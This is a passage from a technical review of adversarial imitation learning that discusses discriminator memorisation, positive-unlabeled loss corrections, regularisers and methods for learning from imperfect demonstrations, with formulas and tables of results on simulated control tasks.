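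Without the absorbing state, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other rewards on these tasks, but adding the state removed this advantage. The policies had apparently been learning largely from the sign of the reward. The return achieved with a regulariser on such a task is therefore weak evidence about the discriminator unless the experiment includes an absorbing state or keeps all episodes the same length. Xu and Denil's tests are better in this respect because their episodes have fixed lengths, 1,000 steps on walker and 400 on the arm tasks.

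Orsini and colleagues also found that normalising the inputs, which could help or hurt performance, often affected it more than the choice of reward function or reinforcement learning algorithm. They warn that varying one setting while fixing others that interact with it can give misleading results. This warning applies to Xu and Denil's comparison, which used one discriminator learning rate throughout, so a different rate might increase or reduce nn-PUGAIL's advantage.

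### Limiting information and damping the training

The information bottleneck, which Peng and colleagues introduced to adversarial imitation in 2018, is another alternative to the PU loss. Xu and Denil describe it as hiding information from the discriminator. In the usual version, an encoder turns each input into a noisy code, and the discriminator classifies the code. A penalty keeps the average information in the code below a chosen level.

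Telling two equally common classes apart without error requires one bit of information, or 0.69 nats. If the penalty keeps the code below that level, the discriminator can't separate demonstrations from rollouts perfectly, even on its training data. This guards against saturation differently from the non-negative risk correction, and it requires no assumption about how many rollouts succeed. However, the penalty doesn't control which information the encoder keeps. The encoder could preserve the brightness of the light or details that identify a particular recording, and discard the position of the gripper.

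Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *C-GAIL*, use control theory, the study of how to steer changing systems towards a desired state. They describe the policy and the discriminator D as a system of differential equations, where the desired state is a policy identical to the expert and a D of 1/2 everywhere. They prove that GAIL does not settle there, because the entropy term in its objective keeps pushing the policy towards more random actions. Setting the weight λ of that term to zero removes this obstacle. Ho and Ermon had done so on every task but one, so the theorem doesn't explain most of the trouble with the original method.

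Their remedy subtracts a penalty from the objective that the discriminator maximises:

(k/2)(D − 1/2)², averaged over expert and policy samples.

The penalty pulls D back toward 1/2 more strongly the further D is from that value. Luo and colleagues prove that a fuller version, which also corrects the policy's updates, is stable near the desired state in a simplified setting with single-step episodes. That version requires the expert's action probabilities, which are what the policy is meant to learn, so in practice they use only the discriminator's part. This part alone has no such guarantee.

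The penalty would stop a memorising discriminator short of D = 1 only if k is large enough. At a state that occurs only in the demonstrations, D maximises log D − (k/2)(D − 1/2)². The first term pushes D up with strength 1/D, and the penalty pushes it down with strength k(D − 1/2). When k is below 2, the upward push is stronger all the way to D = 1, so the penalty slows memorising without stopping it. When k is 10, the two balance at D = 0.65. A state that occurs only in the rollouts would then settle at D = 0.35, where the reward is 0.43. The rewards no longer vanish, but they are still the same for every rollout.

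Luo and colleagues tested k at 0.1, 1 and 10, and report that training was generally faster and steadier than GAIL's with all three. Since the two lower values can't permanently restrain a memorising discriminator, the improvement probably comes mostly from damping the swings between policy and discriminator. They also added the penalty to a GAIL variant that uses a replay buffer, and tested it with four demonstrations on five simulated locomotion and arm tasks. With the penalty, the variant reached the expert's return about five times as fast on Hopper and twice as fast on HalfCheetah. By the end of training, the policy's states were less than half as far from the expert's as they were without the penalty on all five tasks. In a separate comparison with plain GAIL, the average return on Ant rose from 2,087 to 2,411, against the expert's 2,408, and the spread between runs fell from 187 to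 21.

The penalty is a serious alternative when training is unstable and demonstrations are few. It is simpler to use than the PU loss, which requires guessing a success rate, because its target is known: D should output 1/2 when the policy matches the expert perfectly. But it penalises every departure from 1/2, including low scores for a policy that is actually bad. The experiments measured return, speed and distance from the expert, so they don't show whether the discriminator still recognised new demonstrations.

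### Rankings that change with the task

A more recent comparison suggests that the ranking of regularisers from 2021 doesn't apply everywhere. Chirra and colleagues used a language model to search for a better way of turning the discriminator's output into a reward. The model repeatedly combined existing reward functions, and the experimenters kept the candidates whose policies ended up closest to the expert. After 200 candidates, the best was

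r = 0.5 · sigmoid(x) · (tanh(x) + 1),

where x is the discriminator's raw output. Since sigmoid(x) is D, this simplifies to D³/(D² + (1 − D)²). The reward always lies between 0 and 1, and it is close to zero for states that look nothing like the expert's.

They then tested this reward and GAIL's with several regularisers on three small video games, using settings from Orsini and colleagues. The table shows scores averaged over the three games, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

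| Regulariser | GAIL's reward | Discovered reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weight decay | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.32 | 0.80 |

Spectral normalisation, the best regulariser in the 2021 study, was by far the worst for GAIL here, and GAIL did best with no regulariser at all. With the discovered reward, spectral normalisation did no harm on average. One possible explanation is that it kept the discriminator's raw output, x, close to zero, where a small change in x makes a proportionally larger difference to the discovered reward than to GAIL's. At x = 0, the slope of the discovered reward is 1.5 times its value, compared with 0.72 times for GAIL's reward.

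The discovered reward wouldn't help a policy if the discriminator has memorised the demonstrations. If D is 0.05 on every rollout, GAIL's reward is about 0.05 and the discovered reward is about 0.0001. The discovered reward works when the rollouts' scores are spread across a useful range. Chirra and colleagues found that most raw outputs during training were between −1 and 0, which corresponds to a D between 0.27 and 0.5, so their discriminators were far from saturated.

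These experiments differ from the 2021 study in several ways, including the type of task and the reinforcement learning algorithm, so the cause of the reversal is uncertain. The reversal is a good reason not to assume that a regulariser that helps with a robot-hand task will help elsewhere. The same caution applies to PUGAIL, which this comparison didn't include.

In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran gave six imitation methods the same tuning budget on simulated locomotion. GAIL with later improvements performed consistently well across different numbers of demonstrations, and behavioral cloning was strong when demonstrations were plentiful. A new discriminator loss that beats the 2016 version of GAIL may therefore not beat a well-tuned modern version.

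### Comparisons still missing

None of these experiments isolates the individual effects of the relabelling, the limit and the reverse step. Xu and Denil measured scores on held-out demonstrations for GAIL and nn-PUGAIL but not for PUGAIL, so relabelling alone might have kept those scores just as high. Orsini and colleagues varied the limit but measured only returns. A better experiment would train the same discriminator with the unbiased risk, with the clipped risk and with reverse steps, and record both returns and held-out scores. It would also need several learning rates, because slow learning may explain much of the benefit that people credit to the limit.

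The contribution of augmentation is also unknown, since Xu and Denil always used it with nn-PUGAIL. We don't know how much the limit helps a discriminator that already has spectral normalisation or dropout, because Orsini and colleagues applied one regulariser at a time, although a practitioner could combine the PU loss with another.

More recent uses of the PU risk don't settle these questions. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) applies the non-negative version to offline goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset to reach many goals. Its unlabeled data stay fixed, unlike GAIL's. The language-model studies by Bou and colleagues and by Cai and colleagues don't use the PU risk.

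Varying the number of demonstrations would be especially useful. Xu and Denil used 50 or 200 per task and Orsini and colleagues always used 11, so neither study shows how the benefit changes with more data on the same task. If the correction works mainly by preventing memorisation, its advantage over GAIL should shrink as demonstrations are added, as the benefit of Oracle Filtering did. If the advantage stayed the same, the relabelling would probably be helping in some other way.

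## When the demonstrations themselves are a mixture

nn-PUGAIL treats every demonstration as a success and doubts only the rollouts. But human demonstrators get tired and make mistakes, and Orsini and colleagues suspected that some of their hammer recordings were failures. GAIL trains the policy to reproduce those failures along with everything else. Collecting more demonstrations doesn't help if the same share of them is bad.

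When the demonstrations vary in quality, the designer has to find the good ones. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, score a few demonstrations and extend the scores to the rest. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) criticise and revise this approach in *PN-GAIL*. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* presents UID, a method that needs no scores and compares the demonstrations with the policy's current rollouts. Offline methods, which never run the policy during training, usually start from a small trusted set of demonstrations and a large mixed one. One such method is DWBC, which Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2022) propose in *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*.

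| Method | Positive | Negative | Unlabeled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAIL | demonstrations | rollouts | none |
| nn-PUGAIL | demonstrations | none | rollouts |
| 2IWIL (Wu and colleagues), score classifier | scored demonstrations, weighted by score | the same demonstrations, weighted by 1 minus score | unscored demonstrations |
| PN-GAIL, discriminator | demonstrations, weighted by score | rollouts, plus demonstrations weighted by 1 minus score | none |
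| UID | rollouts | none | demonstrations |
| DWBC | trusted demonstrations | none | stored data of mixed quality |

"Positive" for UID only means the class with a pure sample. Its discriminator still gives rollouts low scores.

UID and DWBC use a pure sample of one class and a mixture of both, so they estimate the loss on the other class by subtraction, as in ordinary PU learning. That estimate can again become negative if the network scores the pure sample differently from similar examples in the mixture.

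### Extending a few scores to the rest

In 2IWIL (two-step importance weighting imitation learning), the score c(x) is the probability that a state-action pair x came from the optimal policy. The people giving scores needn't be able to do the task themselves. Wu and colleagues point out that an ordinary basketball fan can judge a play. If η is the share of optimal pairs in the demonstrations and p(x) is how often x occurs in them, Bayes' rule gives

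p_opt(x) = c(x) p(x)/η.

Weighting each demonstration pair by c/η therefore lets GAIL train as if all the pairs came from the optimal policy.

Most pairs have no score, so a classifier f has to predict it. With L₁ and L₀ as before, one could train f on the scored pairs alone by minimising the average of cL₁ + (1 − c)L₀. To use the unscored pairs as well, Wu and colleagues add mL₀ on them and subtract mL₀ on the scored pairs, where m is the unscored share of the data. Both sets come from the same distribution, so the two changes cancel on average. With the non-negative correction, the risk is

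E_c[cL₁] + max(0, E_c[(1 − m − c)L₀] + m E_u[L₀]),

where E_c averages over scored pairs and E_u over unscored ones.

In Wu and colleagues' experiments m was 0.8, so L₀ has a negative weight for every pair with a score above 0.2. Suppose a third of the scored pairs have c = 1 and the rest have c = 0. A sound classifier that gives 0.99 to optimal pairs and 0.01 to the others, whether or not they are scored, makes the second part about 0.007. A classifier that has memorised the scored pairs and gives 0.01 to every unscored pair lowers it to −1.22. Wu and colleagues saw negative estimates and overfitting in preliminary runs, so they adopted the correction, but they don't report results both with and without it.

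The subtraction is essential in ordinary PU learning, but here it only reduces the variance of the estimate, because the scores already provide information about both classes.

The correction guards against memorising only in the score classifier. The GAIL discriminator that comes afterwards can still memorise, because its best output at a recorded pair that no rollout reproduces is 1 whenever c is above zero. The weights deal with poor demonstrations but do not limit the discriminator's ability to memorise.

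Their other method, IC-GAIL, needs no score classifier. Its discriminator compares all the demonstrations with a blend of rollouts and poor demonstrations, mixed in the proportions η and 1 − η. In the convention used here, it maximises

E_p[log D] + η E_π[log(1 − D)] + E_c[(1 − c) log(1 − D)],

where E_p is an average over all the demonstrations. The blend matches the demonstrations exactly when the policy matches the optimal one. Every term has a positive weight, so there is no impossible estimate to correct, and nothing here discourages memorising either. When η is small the rollouts barely affect the discriminator, so Wu and colleagues gave them a weight of 0.7 in the experiments, where η was about a third. They accept that this biases the objective.

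2IWIL and IC-GAIL were both tested on five simulated locomotion tasks. An optimal policy and two half-trained ones supplied equal numbers of state-action pairs, and a pretrained classifier, used in place of human scorers, scored 20% of them. Both methods beat GAIL by a wide margin, whether GAIL trained on all the pairs or only on the scored ones. IC-GAIL learned more slowly than 2IWIL but came close to the optimal policy on every task except Walker2d, where the improvement was smaller. When GAIL trained on only the scored pairs but with correct weights, it got about 20% of the way from a random policy to the optimal one on Walker2d and at least 40% on the other tasks, so the unscored pairs were clearly useful.

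Some of the datasets were tiny. Hopper had only 16 unscored pairs and 4 scored ones, which a network with two hidden layers of 100 units could easily memorise. Hopper would have been a good place to test the correction.

### Is a frequent action a good one?

Liu and colleagues object that 2IWIL favours actions that are common in the demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrators in some state choose action A five times as often as action B, and A scores 0.2 while B scores 0.8. The total weight is 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 for A and 0.8 for B, so the discriminator treats A as more expert-like even though B has the better score.

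I don't think this is an error if the scores mean what Wu and colleagues say they mean.

If c is the probability that a pair came from the optimal policy, then the optimal policy chooses A more often, about 56% of the time. The objection holds only if the scores measure how good an action is.

PN-GAIL also uses the low scores as evidence against a pair. Its discriminator maximises

E_π[log(1 − D)] + E_p[c log D] + E_p[(1 − c) log(1 − D)],

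and the ideal one is D* = cp/(p + p_π). The reward −log(1 − D*) can then never exceed −log(1 − c), however common the pair is. That is 0.22 for A and 1.61 for B, whereas 2IWIL's reward has no upper limit. The table works through the example for a policy that currently chooses each action half the time, and shows where each method would settle with an ideal discriminator.

| | Action A | Action B |
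| --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Share of the demonstrations | 83% | 17% |
| 2IWIL's reward | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| PN-GAIL's reward | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Final policy with 2IWIL | 56% | 44% |
| Final policy with PN-GAIL | 28% | 72% |

Liu and colleagues prove that, with an ideal discriminator, the policy minimises

2 JSD(p_π, p) − KL(p_π, p₁) − (1 − η) KL(p_non, p₁)

plus a constant. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, KL is another measure of how far apart two distributions are, p_non describes the poor demonstrations, and p₁ is a weighted average of p_π and p_non. The first term draws the policy towards all the demonstrations and the other two push it away from the poor ones. They conclude that PN-GAIL learns an optimal policy. That follows if good and poor demonstrations never share a state-action pair. Where they overlap, as in the example, the policy goes past the optimal one and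 chooses A half as often as it should. If the scores rate quality, of course, choosing A less often may be exactly what the designer wants.

2IWIL failed on Pendulum and PN-GAIL did well, but the scores there were normalised rewards, which rate quality, rather than the probabilities 2IWIL assumes. A mediocre policy also supplied four times as many demonstrations as the optimal one. The other five tasks used the demonstrations and scores from Wu and colleagues' code. PN-GAIL had the highest returns on those tasks too, so its advantage doesn't depend entirely on the Pendulum scores.

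Part of the advantage comes from a better score classifier. Liu and colleagues noticed that the negative weights in 2IWIL's risk push high-scoring pairs towards a prediction of 1 and unscored pairs towards 0. They add a matching pair of terms in L₁ to balance this, and keep the sum of all the added terms between −ε and ε, with ε at 0.01 on most tasks. The risk can therefore never fall more than ε below the ordinary loss on the scored pairs. This replaces the one-sided limit at zero. The average error of the predicted scores fell on every task:

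| Task | 2IWIL's classifier | PN-GAIL's classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 0.213 | 0.056 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.184 | 0.057 |
| Hopper | 0.307 | 0.169 |
| Pendulum | 0.126 | 0.097 |
| Swimmer | 0.362 | 0.286 |
| Walker2d | 0.132 | 0.014 |

Liu and colleagues write 2IWIL's risk without the non-negative limit, so it is unclear whether their version of the older classifier used it. If it didn't, adding the 2017 correction to that classifier might have produced some of this improvement.

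In a separate comparison with methods that learn from rankings, PN-GAIL's average return on Pendulum was −466, and the best of the other methods reached −582. The optimal policy scores −117 on this task and a random one about −1,201. On Ant, with ten mediocre demonstrations for each optimal one, PN-GAIL averaged 2,960 and the best of the other methods 2,337, compared with 4,272 for the optimal policy. PN-GAIL therefore got roughly 70% of the way from random to optimal on both tasks, with a large spread between runs (133 on Pendulum and 851 on Ant).

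The two-sided limit removes the incentive for extreme predictions, but a classifier can still memorise the scored pairs through the ordinary loss. PN-GAIL's discriminator uses neither a subtraction nor a limit. If it memorises the demonstrations, it will output c at each recorded pair instead of 1, and still give every rollout a score near 0. It therefore addresses mislabelled demonstrations but not memorisation.

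### Comparing demonstrations with the current policy

Scores cost effort, and UID does without them. It assumes that a share η of the demonstrations looks like the policy's current rollouts, and subtracts that share to estimate the loss on the rest:

max(0, E_e[−log D] − η E_π[−log D]) + η E_π[−log(1 − D)].

This is the corrected PU risk with the roles exchanged. Early in training the policy performs poorly, so the demonstrations that resemble its rollouts are mostly poor. Subtracting them leaves the good ones for the policy to imitate. As the policy improves, its rollouts resemble the good demonstrations more, and the poor ones regain influence on training. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* describes this as self-paced learning, in which a model starts with good examples and gradually learns from the others.

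The ideal discriminator for this objective is 1 − η/w wherever the density ratio w exceeds η, which makes the reward log(w/η). The paper's theorem swaps the two mixture weights, so it gives an output of η at a perfect match instead of 1 − η. Suppose half the demonstrations show good behaviour, half show poor behaviour, and η is 0.5.

| Policy's time on good behaviour | GAIL's reward, good / poor | UID's reward, good / poor |
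| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 2.40 / 0.42 | 3.00 / 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.49 / 1.25 | 0.22 / 1.61 |

UID favours good behaviour more strongly than GAIL at first, but both settle at the same point, where the policy behaves poorly half the time, as the demonstrations do. If the policy becomes better than that, UID pulls it back more strongly than GAIL does. The paper's own theorem also shows that the policy ends up imitating the whole mixture. Any lasting gain must come from stopping training before this point or from a discriminator that isn't ideal.

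In experiments on Ant, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, UID's improvement over GAIL was statistically significant at the 5% level in four of six cases. The demonstrations came in equal numbers from one optimal policy and three worse ones, which were either half-trained or had noise added to their actions. On Ant, UID stayed ahead of GAIL as the share of optimal demonstrations fell from a half to a sixth. WGAIL, which estimates scores during training, was the best method at a half but no better than GAIL below a quarter. An η of 0.7 usually worked best, whatever the true share of optimal demonstrations. UID also did best of five methods at fitting a nut onto a peg after learning from ten human recordings, three of which counted as optimal.

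PU-GAIL, which treats the rollouts as unlabeled, did about as well as plain GAIL or slightly worse on these demonstrations. This is expected because it still treats every demonstration as expert behavior.

GAIL's discriminator scored both good and poor demonstrations as expert, whereas UID's discriminator told them apart. The accuracy of UID's discriminator on the good demonstrations then fell during training, as the reward calculation above would predict. However, the test used the same demonstrations as training, so it can't show whether the discriminator had memorised them.

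UID's limit can in principle detect memorising. With the scores from the nn-PUGAIL example, 0.95 on the demonstrations and 0.05 on the rollouts, the limited part is again −1.447. But the published algorithm uses a plain maximum, which reduces the downward push on the rollouts' raw outputs from 0.50 to 0.025 without reversing it, so the limit slows memorising but doesn't undo it.

### Weighting a fixed dataset

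In offline methods, the discriminator can also memorise the unlabeled data, because it is trained on the same mixed data throughout. Its scores on those data determine what the policy learns. If it has memorised which examples came from the mixed set, it will score the good ones there near 0, and the policy won't learn from them.

*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) uses separate remedies for the two problems. A PU loss accounts for good episodes in the mixed data. To reduce memorising, the method alters the images at random and trains the reward model on only half of the mixed data, so that it later scores episodes it was not trained on. The policy then learns from all the data with offline reinforcement learning. The table shows average returns on two robot-arm tasks.

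| How the data get their rewards | Slide | Stack banana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 for demonstrations, 0 for everything else | 58 | 208 |
| Reward model with altered images and split data | 173 | 232 |
| The same with the PU loss | 214 | 257 |
| The same with TRAIL's constraint instead | 224 | 178 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

Żołna and colleagues note that the first row behaves like a reward model that has memorised everything. Moving to a regularised model gained 115 points on the sliding task and 24 on stacking, and the PU loss added another 41 and 25. Each row averages only three runs, but the further gain from the PU loss is unusually direct evidence that mislabelling does its own harm even after other measures have reduced memorising.

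DWBC uses behavioural cloning instead of reinforcement learning, and weights it with the output of a discriminator trained with the unbiased PU risk. A pair from the mixed data gets a weight of 1/(1 − D), with D kept between 0.1 and 0.9, so the weights run from 1.1 to 10. This filtering is fairly gentle. If 95% of the mixed pairs are poor and the discriminator is always right, the poor pairs still have about twice the total weight of the good ones.

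Nothing in DWBC keeps the PU risk from falling below zero. Keeping D within bounds limits how negative the risk can become, if the bounds apply there too, but the discriminator can still lower its loss by separating the trusted pairs from similar ones in the mixed data. DWBC's loss therefore addresses only mislabelling. *Offline Imitation Learning with Variational Counterfactual Reasoning* (2023) describes discriminator-based methods as prone to overfitting and adds artificial examples to DWBC's training data, but leaves the loss unchanged. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) adapts DWBC to data that include known bad demonstrations by training a discriminator for each kind and subtracting one output from the other. The losses in both papers still contain the PU subtraction with no limit at zero.

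Xu and colleagues also give the discriminator the probability that the current policy assigns to each recorded action, reasoning that a good policy will assign high probability to expert actions. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023) objects that the discriminator then no longer has to estimate the data distribution, and reports that DWBC did well on only one of two kinds of task. Using this probability may also cause a problem if the policy has memorised the trusted demonstrations. The policy will then assign high probability to exactly those actions, which would help the discriminator recognise them.

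In *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023), removing PU learning hurt performance considerably in some settings, but swapping one PU technique for another made less difference than the other changes tested. This fits the 2021 results on online imitation, where treating rollouts as unlabeled sometimes helped even without the limit.

No PU loss helps the learner use good behaviour that looks unlike the trusted demonstrations. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) points out that weighting data by its resemblance to the expert wastes such behaviour, and instead weights recorded actions by whether they seem better than the current policy's.

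### Giving the discriminator a target

Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, regularise an offline discriminator without a PU risk. They are concerned with cases where mixed data vastly outnumber expert data, which makes the discriminator unstable early in training. They first estimate how common each pair is in the expert data, p_E, and in the mixed data, p_S. Each estimate multiplies a smooth model of the states by the action probabilities of a policy cloned from that dataset. The discriminator then pays a penalty of

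λ (D − p_E/(p_E + p_S))².

The theoretical argument for the penalty is that a larger mixed dataset shifts the ideal discriminator towards low scores and the penalty shifts it back. This is true if the loss sums over all the examples, but GAIL averages over each dataset separately, which already removes the shift. The penalty is probably more useful when data is scarce, because it gives the discriminator a graded target at each recorded pair instead of the ordinary loss's target of exactly 1 or 0.

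That discourages memorising, provided the estimates haven't themselves memorised the expert demonstrations. The cloned expert policy could easily memorise them when there are few. Memorising also tends to get worse as training goes on, but the penalty weakens, with λ at 1 for the first 10,000 steps and about 0.08 by step 100,000.

Yoon and Seo added the penalty to ISWBC, an existing method that weights cloning by an estimated density ratio, and trained it with 10,000 expert demonstrations. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, the score rose from 82.5 to 88.0 on Hopper, from 81.8 to 84.9 on HalfCheetah, from 73.9 to 78.4 on Walker2d and from 66.8 to 71.4 on Ant. Yoon and Seo say their method assumes that the states in the mixed data don't overlap with those in the expert data. PU learning assumes nearly the opposite, that the mixed data contain examples like the expert's, so the two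 approaches suit different datasets.
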